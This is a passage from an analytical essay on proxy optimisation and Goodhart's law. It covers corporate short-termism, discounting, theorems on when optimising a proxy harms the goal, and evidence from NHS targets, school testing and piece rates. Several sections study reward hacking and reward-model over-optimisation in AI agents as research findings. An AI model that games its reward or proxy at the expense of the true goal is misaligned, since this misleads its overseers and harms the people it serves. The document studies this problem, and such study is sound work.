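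In the interviews, executives explained why someone who cared about the long run might still do this. Investors assume a healthy company can always find a few more cents of earnings, so when a company misses its target, they suspect a more serious problem. One executive compared this to seeing one cockroach and assuming there are hundreds behind the walls. Many thought giving up some long-term value was less harmful than missing the target. They said bonuses mattered less to them than the share price and their own reputations, though executives may find it easier to admit to caring about the share price.

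These numbers may be unreliable, because only 10.4% of the executives approached took part and people don't always do what they say they would. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) went further and claimed that companies destroy more value by striving to hit earnings targets than investors had lost in recent high-profile frauds. That claim is much less certain than the answers themselves, because it is hard to put a dollar figure on the small or moderate sacrifices executives said they would make.

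Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, matched American companies listed on the stock market with private companies of similar size in the same industry, using data from 2001 to 2011. Private companies usually have only a few owners, who often run the business and cannot easily sell their shares, so they should feel less pressure from the share price. The private companies increased their fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, by an average of 6.8% of total assets each year, compared with 3.7% for the public companies.

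Public companies also responded less to new opportunities, which suggests that private owners weren't simply investing too much. When sales growth was 10 percentage points higher, investment rose by about 1.2% of assets at private companies and about 0.3% at public ones. Asker and colleagues then compared industries by how strongly share prices react to earnings news. Where prices didn't react, public and private companies responded equally to opportunities, and the gap grew as the reaction became stronger. This is the most convincing part of the study, because a general taste for expansion among private owners wouldn't produce that pattern.

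The largest tenth of public companies were an exception. They responded to opportunities more strongly than the private companies did, and they probably account for a large share of all corporate investment. Asker and colleagues also had no figures for private companies' research spending, which matters if public companies tend to build fewer factories and do more research. Other comparisons have had different results. Public natural gas producers reacted more to changes in the gas price than private ones did, and a study of manufacturers that left the stock market found no increase in productivity afterwards.

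The economist Steven Kaplan doubts that short-termism is a serious problem in American companies. People have been warning about it since around 1980, and he argues that if they had been right, the neglected investments should have shown up as falling profits within a decade or two. Profits later rose to historically high levels. Investors who fund young companies for the long run should also have earned exceptional returns from the opportunities that public companies missed, but they haven't done so consistently. Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, adds that spending on research has grown and that investors have put very high values on technology companies whose profits were years away. He thinks people blame the stock market for weak investment that has other causes.

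These are good arguments against the idea that short-termism has crippled the economy, but many companies could still each sacrifice a little of their future while total profits rose. In newer research, Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen compared the same company at different times, looking at periods when chief executives were about to become free to sell shares they had received years earlier. Growth in investment fell around these dates. The dates were mostly fixed long in advance, so they are unlikely to coincide with a shortage of good projects.

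In 2023 the economist Stephen Terry reported that research spending grew more slowly at companies that just met analysts' forecasts. In his model of the whole economy, this reduced growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over a century, that would leave the economy about 5% smaller than it could have been. This would be a very large loss, but it supports only the weakest of the three conclusions, that some value is lost.

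### When a near reward can stand for the distant future

A reward can arrive soon and still depend on what will happen much later. Imagine a chess student who cares only about her teacher's reaction to her latest move. If the teacher is a grandmaster who judges each move by its effect on the rest of the game, the student can play for the long run without thinking beyond the next few seconds. A share price can work in the same way. Someone who plans to own a share for one year cares about what the next buyer will pay, and that buyer cares about the one after. If *d* is the dividend, *P* the price and δ the discount rate, then

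*P*₀ = (*d*₁ + *P*₁)/(1 + δ),

and *P*₁ depends on *d*₂ and *P*₂ in the same way, and so on. A manager who wants a high share price today could therefore have reason to start a project that will take twenty years.

The best reply to the claim that short-term reward must sacrifice the future is probably that an immediate reward can depend on predicted long-term effects. In training, a forecaster could judge each action an AI system proposes by its likely effects over several decades, and the system could receive its reward as soon as the forecaster approved. Some researchers see this as a safety measure, because the system would not need to make long-term plans of its own.

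This works only if the person giving the reward can predict the distant effects of an action and cares about them. The chess teacher has seen thousands of games end, so she has had many chances to learn when her judgement was wrong. A forecaster who approves an action because of its effects in 2100 cannot check the prediction until then. Share prices have a similar weakness. According to Asker and colleagues, managing for the current price distorts investment when investors don't know how much the company should invest. Cancelling a project raises this year's earnings, and investors may take the increase as good news.

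Managers may sacrifice the future even when investors understand what they are doing. In 1989 the economist Jeremy Stein described a market in which investors know that managers borrow from the future to improve current earnings, so they expect every company to do it and discount the reported figures accordingly. A manager who refuses will look as if his company is doing badly, so he does it too, and nobody gains. Managers are willing to damage the future to improve earnings because investors can learn something about a company's future from them. The executives who worried about cockroaches were describing much the same situation.

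Even if investors were perfectly informed, a share price would reflect only what shareholders will receive and would omit harm to everybody else. It would also discount future profits. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a pound of profit a century from now adds less than a hundredth of a penny to today's price. A share price therefore gives a manager hardly any reason to care about the next two hundred years, though it can give him reason to care about the next twenty.

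### Whether to discount future welfare at all

So far, "sacrificing the future" has meant giving up larger later rewards for smaller early ones. Whether that is wrong depends partly on whether later welfare counts for less. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. In 1992 the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued against it at greater length, saying that distance in time, like distance in space, is no reason to care less about someone's suffering. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years, which very few people would accept on reflection.

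Many economists defend discounting, though often for reasons that have little to do with the date itself. They commonly write the discount rate for future consumption as

δ = ρ + η*g*,

where *g* is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer, and ρ is the discount on welfare itself. If our descendants will be richer than we are, an extra pound will do less for them than for us, and even Ramsey could agree to discount it. Money can also earn a return, so a project that pays less than other investments may be a poor way to help later generations.

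Parfit and Cowen thought that considerations such as how rich our descendants will be and what an investment would return should be counted directly, because a fixed yearly discount is a poor substitute for them. Descendants poorer than us would have a stronger claim, and a return on investment helps them only if somebody makes the investment and leaves it to them.

The remaining dispute is about ρ. Some economists think it should reflect the impatience people show in their own saving and borrowing, since a government ought to respect what its citizens want. Others worry that if ρ were zero, the present generation might have to save most of what it earns, because there may be a very large number of future people whose welfare would count equally. In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern used a ρ of 0.1% a year, solely to allow for the chance that humanity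 will not survive. At that rate, a death in 500 years still counts for about 0.6 of a death today.

Someone who accepts a discount rate ρ of even 2% gives almost no weight to what happens in a thousand years, so they cannot regard a permanent loss as much worse than one that lasts a few centuries. The strongest conclusion, that the loss could be vast as well as permanent, depends on a ρ close to zero. The weaker conclusions hold even with a higher ρ, because a policy can make people worse off within their own lifetimes.

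## When improving a measure makes the outcome worse

A short horizon is only one reason an agent might sacrifice something that matters. The third step of the argument is that an agent with a narrow reward will also damage what the reward leaves out if it optimises that reward hard enough. Whether this happens depends on how the proxy is related to the goal, and there are theorems for both outcomes.

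### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures by cause. Every imperfect measure suffers from *regressional* failure, because a high score is partly luck. Suppose that

*M* = *G* + *E*,

where *M* is the proxy, *G* is the goal and *E* is an error unrelated to the goal. Let *G* and *E* each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The goal and the error then contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each makes up half of any particular score. An option that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2. Anyone who hoped for 4 will be disappointed, but 2 is still much better than the average of 0, and an option that scored 8 would be better still. In this case, pushing harder on the proxy never makes things worse.

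An *extremal* failure happens when the proxy goes beyond the range in which people learned how it relates to the goal. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds faster than it was built to measure. Someone who learned from ordinary winds how much damage to expect at each reading would then badly underestimate the damage from a storm.

In a *causal* failure, using a relationship changes it. A planner might use an accurate map of wind speeds to put many windmills in the windiest valley. The windmills slow the wind, so the map is no longer accurate there.

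*Adversarial* failure occurs when other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own aims. The rat farmers of Hanoi are one example. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention another: universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

The last three mechanisms can do damage, but don't always. If a teacher drills pupils in general exam technique, their marks on one test will be less useful for predicting their marks on another, but the pupils may still have learned as much as before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that, for all four mechanisms, whether more optimisation does harm depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. We need more definite assumptions to say when it will.

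### When the error has a heavy tail

The regressional case is harmless when errors follow a bell curve, because large errors are then very rare. A value ten standard deviations above the average is more than 10¹⁶ times rarer than a value five above it. Some distributions have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are far more common. For instance, if the chance of exceeding a value falls with the cube of that value, doubling the value makes exceeding it only eight times rarer.

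Suppose an employer gives 1,000 applicants fairly accurate scores between 50 and 100, but a clerk misplaces the decimal point in one score at random, multiplying it by ten. If the employer hires the 100 highest scorers, the mistake hardly matters. If he hires only the highest scorer, he gets a random applicant, just as if he had picked one without scoring anyone.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the general version of this problem. They examine how the average goal value of the selected options changes as the minimum proxy score rises. In most of their cases, the error is independent of the goal. When the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and the error has a heavy tail like the one above, the average goal value rises at first and then falls back to ½, the same as choosing at random. This is because,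 when the minimum score is far above what the goal could contribute, only options with a huge error can reach it, and good and bad options are about equally likely to have one.

If the error has a thinner tail, the average goal value rises to a plateau. If both the goal and the error have heavy tails, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, extreme scores mostly reflect high goal values, and the proxy remains an excellent guide.

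El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the limit is the top 49% of options. With a correlation of 0.99, it is about the top 14%. Safely taking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few real measures come close to. But these figures come from cases where the goal has a narrow range. In an example where the goal also had a fairly heavy tail, the harm began only when selection was as strict as about one option in four million.

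Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a similar result for a wide range of heavy-tailed errors. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, selecting ever higher scores brings the expected goal value back to what it was without selection. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value rises without limit. They call the first case "catastrophic Goodhart", but the name overstates the result, since the employer who ended up with a random applicant was no worse off than if he had drawn lots.

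So heavy tails alone support only the weakest of the three conclusions, that some value is lost. Optimising leaves things worse than not optimising only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every goal value, but have a heavier tail for worse options. Selecting for high scores then selects terrible options, and the average goal value falls without limit. Reported profits might behave a little like this if the worst-run companies were the most likely to invent them.

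In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption of independence and defined four regimes by what happens at extreme values of the proxy.

| Regime | The goal at extreme values of the proxy | Assumptions that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent error |
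| Benign | Reaches its maximum, although its correlation with the proxy fades | Goal and error both follow bell curves |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed independent error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more loosely, for any case in which further optimisation does harm. Under the later definition, a goal that falls from its peak back to the average is only a weak case.

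For bell curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that when the proxy is above a high threshold *m*, the expected goal value is approximately

*m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is the covariance between them. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this is *m*/2, as in the regressional example. The quantity *a* + *c* is also the covariance between the goal and the proxy. It follows that under bell curves a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never turns harmful, however hard anyone pushes it.

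In Kwa and colleagues' strong case, the goal cannot fall below 0, and large errors occur mainly where it is close to 0, so strict selection drives the expected goal value to 0. This value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, whereas with independent errors a heavier tail is worse. They also describe a case in which no error has a heavy tail but only middling options have errors, so the highest scores go to middling options. We therefore need to know which options the errors favour as well as how heavy the tail is.

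### When resources are limited

Errors might favour bad options because raising a score takes resources, which have to come from somewhere. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this by describing the state of the world as a list of features that people care about, which might include health, leisure and clean air. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses up some of a limited budget, and each has a lowest possible value. A person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the features, and the machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the budget allows.

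If this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its minimum. Suppose instead that the machine has settled on a state in which clean air, which the proxy omits, is still above its minimum. The machine could reduce clean air slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed budget to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy was not at its highest and the state was not final.

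The machine's objective doesn't have to penalise clean air, and clean air can use very few resources, as long as it uses some. But the proof requires that reducing a feature always frees resources for others. A factory that needs healthy workers can't raise its output by ruining their health, so even an owner who counted only output would preserve it. The theorem is more convincing for things that production doesn't need, such as the workers' health after they retire.

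Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four at 100. Community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimised this proxy, the total value rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. The same eventually happened with every other pair of features.

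If none of the four can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Fully optimising the proxy gives about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

### How much the omitted features matter

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving the omitted features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal", because those features might matter very little. To guarantee harm, they add a condition, now known as Compactness, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction either requires more resources than are available or makes the world very bad. This tends to be true if each feature adds less value, or takes more resources to increase, the more of it there already is. Under Compactness, if an omitted feature can fall low enough, fully optimising the proxy will push the total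 value below any given level. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes this as a set of conditions under which every proxy that lacks one attribute is catastrophic.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it ignores how low the omitted features can actually go. In his example there are two features, *x* and *y*, neither of which can be negative, and the budget is

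2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The goal is *x* + *y*, but the proxy is *x* alone. The best feasible state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. The proxy is highest when *y* is 0 and *x* is about 4.25, which makes the total 4.25. Full optimisation of the proxy therefore makes the world worse if it starts at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but slightly better if it starts at (2, 2), with a total of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't determine whether optimisation helps or harms.

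The example also shows when the harm begins. Suppose an optimiser starts at (3, 3) and reduces *y* only when it cannot raise *x* otherwise.

| *x* | *y* | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the optimiser uses spare budget and the total rises. After that, each gain in *x* reduces *y* by more than the one before, and the last quarter of a unit of *x* reduces *y* by two units. When the optimiser starts from (2, 2), the total also peaks, at 6 when it reaches (4, 2), and then falls to 4.25, so anybody who could see the total would stop at the peak.

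Neth thinks Compactness is too strong because it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we replace *x* + *y* with a formula that ranks every state in the same order but gives only values between 0 and 1. The best state hasn't changed, and optimising the proxy still leads away from it to the same corner. But no state can have a value below 0, however far its features fall, so Compactness no longer holds.

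He proposes two other conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, every state that is best for the goal has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Full optimisation drives all the omitted features to their minimum, so it cannot reach a best state. Under *Actual Balance*, at least one omitted feature starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Full optimisation therefore leaves things worse than they were. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) and not from (2, 2).

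These conditions match the first two of the three conclusions. Minimal Balance implies that some value is lost. It is hard to deny for most real proxies, since it requires only that something outside the measure is worth having. Actual Balance implies that things end up worse than if nobody had optimised. Neth finds it plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. For example, if a university department's papers currently have some significance, no number of papers with no significance would make up for losing it.

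That seems right about research papers, but Actual Balance almost assumes its own conclusion. If losing a feature entirely would be worse than the status quo, and the optimiser will drive that feature to its minimum, little remains to be proved. The condition is still useful because it shows that we need to check how good things are now, how low each omitted feature could go, and whether the optimiser could push it that far.

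Neth points out that the proof about omitted features also covers a proxy that measures something we don't care about and use only because it correlates with something we do care about. The optimiser sacrifices what we care about as soon as it competes with the proxy for resources, which helps to explain why correlations break down when we optimise the proxy.

A proxy can mislead even when it includes the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a very large reward for reaching its final goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a smaller reward for a state on the way to the goal, the agent can earn a higher average reward by staying there and never reaching the goal.

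### Welfare now and welfare later

Neth suggests happiness and beauty as the two features in his example, but we can instead let *x* be welfare now and *y* be welfare later, and suppose that both matter equally. An agent that counts only present welfare is then optimising a proxy that omits a feature, so a measure that covers only the near term is a special case of one that is too narrow. The agent will raise present welfare to 4.25 and leave none for later.

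Most agents give the future some weight. Suppose this one maximises *x* + *wy*, where *w* is the weight it gives to later welfare. With *w* = 0.5, it chooses about 3.74 now and 2.74 later, for a total of 6.47, so halving the weight of the future reduces the total by less than 3% from the best possible. With *w* = 0.1, the total falls to 5.05. Once *w* is below about 0.05, the agent leaves nothing for later, just as it would if its reward omitted later welfare.

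An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per step gives about 5% of full weight, or less, to anything more than about 293 steps away. The exact figures depend on the shape of this budget and shouldn't be applied to anything else, but they suggest that moderate impatience may do little harm, while a low enough weight on the future is as bad as none.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is completely safe. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change in behaviour can raise its expected value while lowering the expected value of the true reward.

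Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can't raise its score by doing something the owner likes less, so the proxy is unhackable. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Leaving rooms out of the reward is safe here only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more to the owner than any single rewarded room.

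Even the safe version is safe only if the robot either always cleans a room or never cleans it. If it can also clean a room on some days and not others, cleaning the attic one day in ten scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the kitchen every day, although the owner gets a tenth as much from it.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all ways of behaving exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two gives every way of behaving the same value. This holds even if we consider only behaviour that scores close to the maximum. If the agent has only finitely many ways to behave, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but it may be hard to find.

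This rules out nearly every guarantee of safety, but it doesn't predict harm. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of behaviours the wrong way round, however unlikely the agent is to try either of them. For example, solving climate change would score badly on a dishwashing robot's proxy and very well on the true reward. That makes the proxy hackable, even though nobody expected the robot to learn how to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

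*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more forgiving test. It starts from an existing way of behaving, such as how people typically drive, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking only if it produces a lower true reward than that baseline. This comes much closer to testing whether optimisation makes the outcome worse.

### From the theorems to real cases

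Most of these theorems describe a limit, in which the proxy reaches its maximum or the selection becomes infinitely strict, so they don't show how soon the harm occurs. Neth says that we can't infer this without further assumptions about how the optimiser moves. In his example, an optimiser that started at (3, 3) could achieve 80% of the possible gain in *x* before the total fell below its starting value. Nearly all the net harm came from the last fifth of that gain, and many real efforts to improve a measure never get that far.

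How far they get depends on how many options the optimiser can try and how much of the world it controls. With the bell curves of the regressional example, about one option in 430 scores 4 or higher. A hiring committee might look at 430 applicants but will never look at four million, as an automated search easily could. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) mentions several proposals to reduce the risk from bad objectives by limiting optimisation power. Outside events can also interfere with the optimiser. Neth accepts that an optimiser without enough control over the world might never drive the omitted features to their minimum, though he thinks counting on this would be unwise.

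There is very little evidence on whether real errors have heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of which tasks produce heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are programs that learn to predict human ratings and then score a language model's output. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but the scores were too small and the text too improbable to cause the failure in their theorem. Two models are weak evidence about others, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

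El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails appear when a system changes the environment it acts on. In a small simulation, a program recommended content to a user whose tastes drifted towards whatever he had already seen. The measure used to choose the program's settings underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 possible settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the setting with the best measured score produced less than 2% of the satisfaction possible under the best setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence, but it does show that choosing the setting with the best score can give a very poor result even when the measure correlates well with the goal.

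Independence is probably the weaker assumption in practice. If errors in reward models were light-tailed and independent of the goal, optimising against those models should never reduce performance on the goal, yet experiments with small reward models have found that it does. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the goal, because text that a reward model greatly overrates tends to have features that people dislike. They add that better searches might still find heavy-tailed errors. If they are right about dependence, light-tailed errors are not a reason to trust a reward model until somebody has checked its highest-scoring outputs.

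## Measured targets in organisations and in personal life

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine drives down whatever its proxy leaves out because everything draws on the same budget. Economists had described the same trade-off in ordinary jobs thirty years earlier, where the budget is a worker's effort. Evidence from real workplaces is more mixed than the theory might suggest, since some measured targets did terrible harm but others did a lot of good.

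### Paying for one task out of several

Most employees earn a fixed wage, which used to puzzle economists. If people work harder when their pay depends on results, employers should pay for results far more often than they do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, proposed an explanation based on the parts of a job that nobody can measure.

One example is a homeowner who hires a builder. She can easily check whether he finishes on time, but she can't measure his courtesy or his attention to detail. In the model, how tired the builder gets depends only on his total effort. He is happy to work up to a certain point without extra pay, and until then he doesn't mind how he divides his time.

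Suppose that point is 8 hours a day, and that a day's work is worth √(*ab*) to the homeowner, where *a* is the hours the builder spends on care and *b* the hours he spends on speed. If she pays a fixed wage and asks for 4 hours of each, the day is worth 4. If she adds a bonus for speed, he can earn more only by spending time on speed, so he stops taking care. Even if the bonus persuades him to work 10 hours, the day is worth √(0 × 10) = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential, as here, a fixed wage is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. They think this is why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can monitor its quality.

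Most jobs are less extreme. When one task is measurable and another isn't, the best rate of pay for each unit of measured output is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more work on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ measures how much harder one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes tiring as the worker does more of it. The worker's dislike of risk is *r*, and σ² is the amount of noise in the measure.

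If the measure is perfect, σ² is 0 and only the top line matters. If both tasks are worth 1 and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5, half of what the measured task is worth. If the unmeasured task is worth 3 instead, the best rate is −0.5, so the employer would like to discourage measured output. But a worker can usually produce less on purpose, so in practice the employer does best to pay nothing for measured output, even though the measure is perfectly accurate.

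The case for weak incentives depends on work on one task making the other harder. If teaching basic skills instead makes it easier to teach pupils to think, *C*₁₂ is negative and, under the formula, the employer should reward basic skills more strongly.

An employer can sometimes separate the measurable tasks from the rest by giving them to different people. Ownership can help too. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that people who ran a McDonald's or Burger King as a franchise paid the company at most 10% of their sales, which amounts to a commission of at least 90%, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive. Unlike a hired manager on the same commission, the franchisee owns much of the restaurant's future value, so he has a reason not to ruin it for the sake of this month's sales.

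### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the British government published star ratings for National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England, based largely on a few key targets. Managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt the system, which made it something close to an experiment on the effects of targets. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the English system "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning.

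The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Some of this was gaming. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" longer times to just under eight. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a limit on how long patients could spend on trolleys by moving the trolleys into hallways and calling them beds.

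In the most serious case Bevan and Hood report, a major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's own incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and this is probably an underestimate.

Nobody knows how common such gaming was, because nobody audited the figures systematically. The inquiries that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in between 7% and 33% of the organisations they examined. In the official figures for 2004/05, 96% of emergency patients finished within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Bevan and Hood conclude that the improvements might be genuine or might be offset by losses that the targets didn't measure.

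In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared how hospital waits changed in England after waiting-time targets were introduced with how they changed in Scotland over the same years, so that anything affecting both countries equally would cancel out. Relative to Scotland, the average wait for planned treatment fell by 13 days, and the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days.

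Hospitals don't appear to have achieved this by neglecting other work. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, emergency admissions didn't fall, and hospitals didn't send patients home sooner. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points from an average of 1.7%, and among heart attack patients it fell by 2.1 points from an average of 15.8%. Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals with each other and found no sign that those under more pressure from the targets had higher death rates.

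Propper and colleagues did find that hospitals under pressure suspended or removed more patients from the waiting list, which stopped those patients counting towards the target. Each quarter, a hospital near the top of the range of pressure suspended about 70 more patients and removed about 180 more than one near the bottom, though it also admitted 400 more. They suspect that the suspensions and removals were mostly better list management. They admit that their measures of quality are crude and only include patients who received treatment, so the measures miss anyone a hospital removed from the list and never treated. The measures also miss people who went blind waiting for a follow-up appointment, because death rates don't record blindness. National averages are good evidence that the targets did more good than harm overall, but they can't rule out serious harm to a small group.

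Waiting time may also have shifted to before the official wait, which began only when a specialist put the patient on the list. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes Marques and colleagues, who studied joint replacements between 2006 and 2009. They found that official waits fell drastically but total waits in hospital care did not, because patients with shorter official waits had spent longer being prepared for the list. Most of these years came after the period Propper and colleagues studied, so both findings could be right.

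Studies of the four-hour emergency target agree that waits fell but are similarly divided about side effects. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England and found dramatic improvements between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the target distorted doctors' decisions. Many patients left the department just before four hours, and they estimated what would have happened without that deadline. With the target, doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital, and many of the extra admissions seemed to be placeholders made to meet the deadline.

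Yet among the patients whom the target affected, deaths within 30 days fell by 14%. The benefit varied with the severity of patients' conditions, as did the change in their waits. It hardly varied with ward crowding, although crowding strongly affected whether doctors admitted people. Gruber and colleagues infer that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives. Their estimate depends on the hurried patients being similar to the rest, which they could check only for characteristics that hospitals record. If they are right, doctors had underestimated the danger of waiting, and a crude target corrected for this.

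### Test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave her geography pupils the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own rating. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) measured how often such cheating happens in Chicago, where low scores could have serious consequences for schools. They searched test results for classrooms where scores changed unexpectedly and the pattern of answers was suspicious. For example, a class's scores might rise sharply one year and fall sharply the next, and several of its pupils might give the same run of answers to hard questions.

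"Rotten Apples" estimates that serious cheating on standardized tests by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's public elementary classrooms each year. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, which suggests that some of the cheats would have been honest under weaker pressure.

Chicago then let Jacob and Levitt test their method. In spring 2002 the city retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms where they had judged cheating likely. But *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) reports that classrooms with large gains and no suspicious answers kept their gains, so some of the improvement was real.

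Schools can also raise scores without cheating. In a 2005 study of Chicago, Brian Jacob found that scores rose on the test that mattered to schools, without a comparable rise on a state test that did not matter to them. As the multitask model predicts, schools also shifted attention away from science and social studies, which carried lower stakes.

Thomas Dee and Jacob (2011) found a more encouraging result for the whole country. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made every American state hold schools to account for test scores, which some states already did. Dee and Jacob compared those states with the ones for which the law was new, using a national test that had no consequences for schools, so teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for it. By 2007 the law had raised the maths scores of nine- and ten-year-olds by about 0.23 standard deviations. Older pupils also improved somewhat,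 particularly those from groups that usually did badly, but there was no evidence of improvement in reading. Children do seem to have learned more maths, but the test didn't measure whether they became less curious, as opponents of such schemes had feared.

### Windscreens and bank accounts

*Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), Edward Lazear's study of piece rates, describes the best-known case in which tying pay closely to a measured task worked well. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windscreens, switched from paying its installers by the hour to paying them for each windscreen. It switched at different times in different places, so Lazear could follow the same workers before and after. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the rise came from the same people working faster, and the rest came mostly from the company attracting and keeping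 faster workers. Pay rose by about 10%.

Paying installers for each windscreen they fit gives them a reason to work carelessly. But a badly fitted windscreen leaks or breaks, the customer complains, and the company knows who fitted it. Safelite made installers responsible for fixing their faulty work without extra pay. Nearly everything that mattered to the customer was therefore soon measured.

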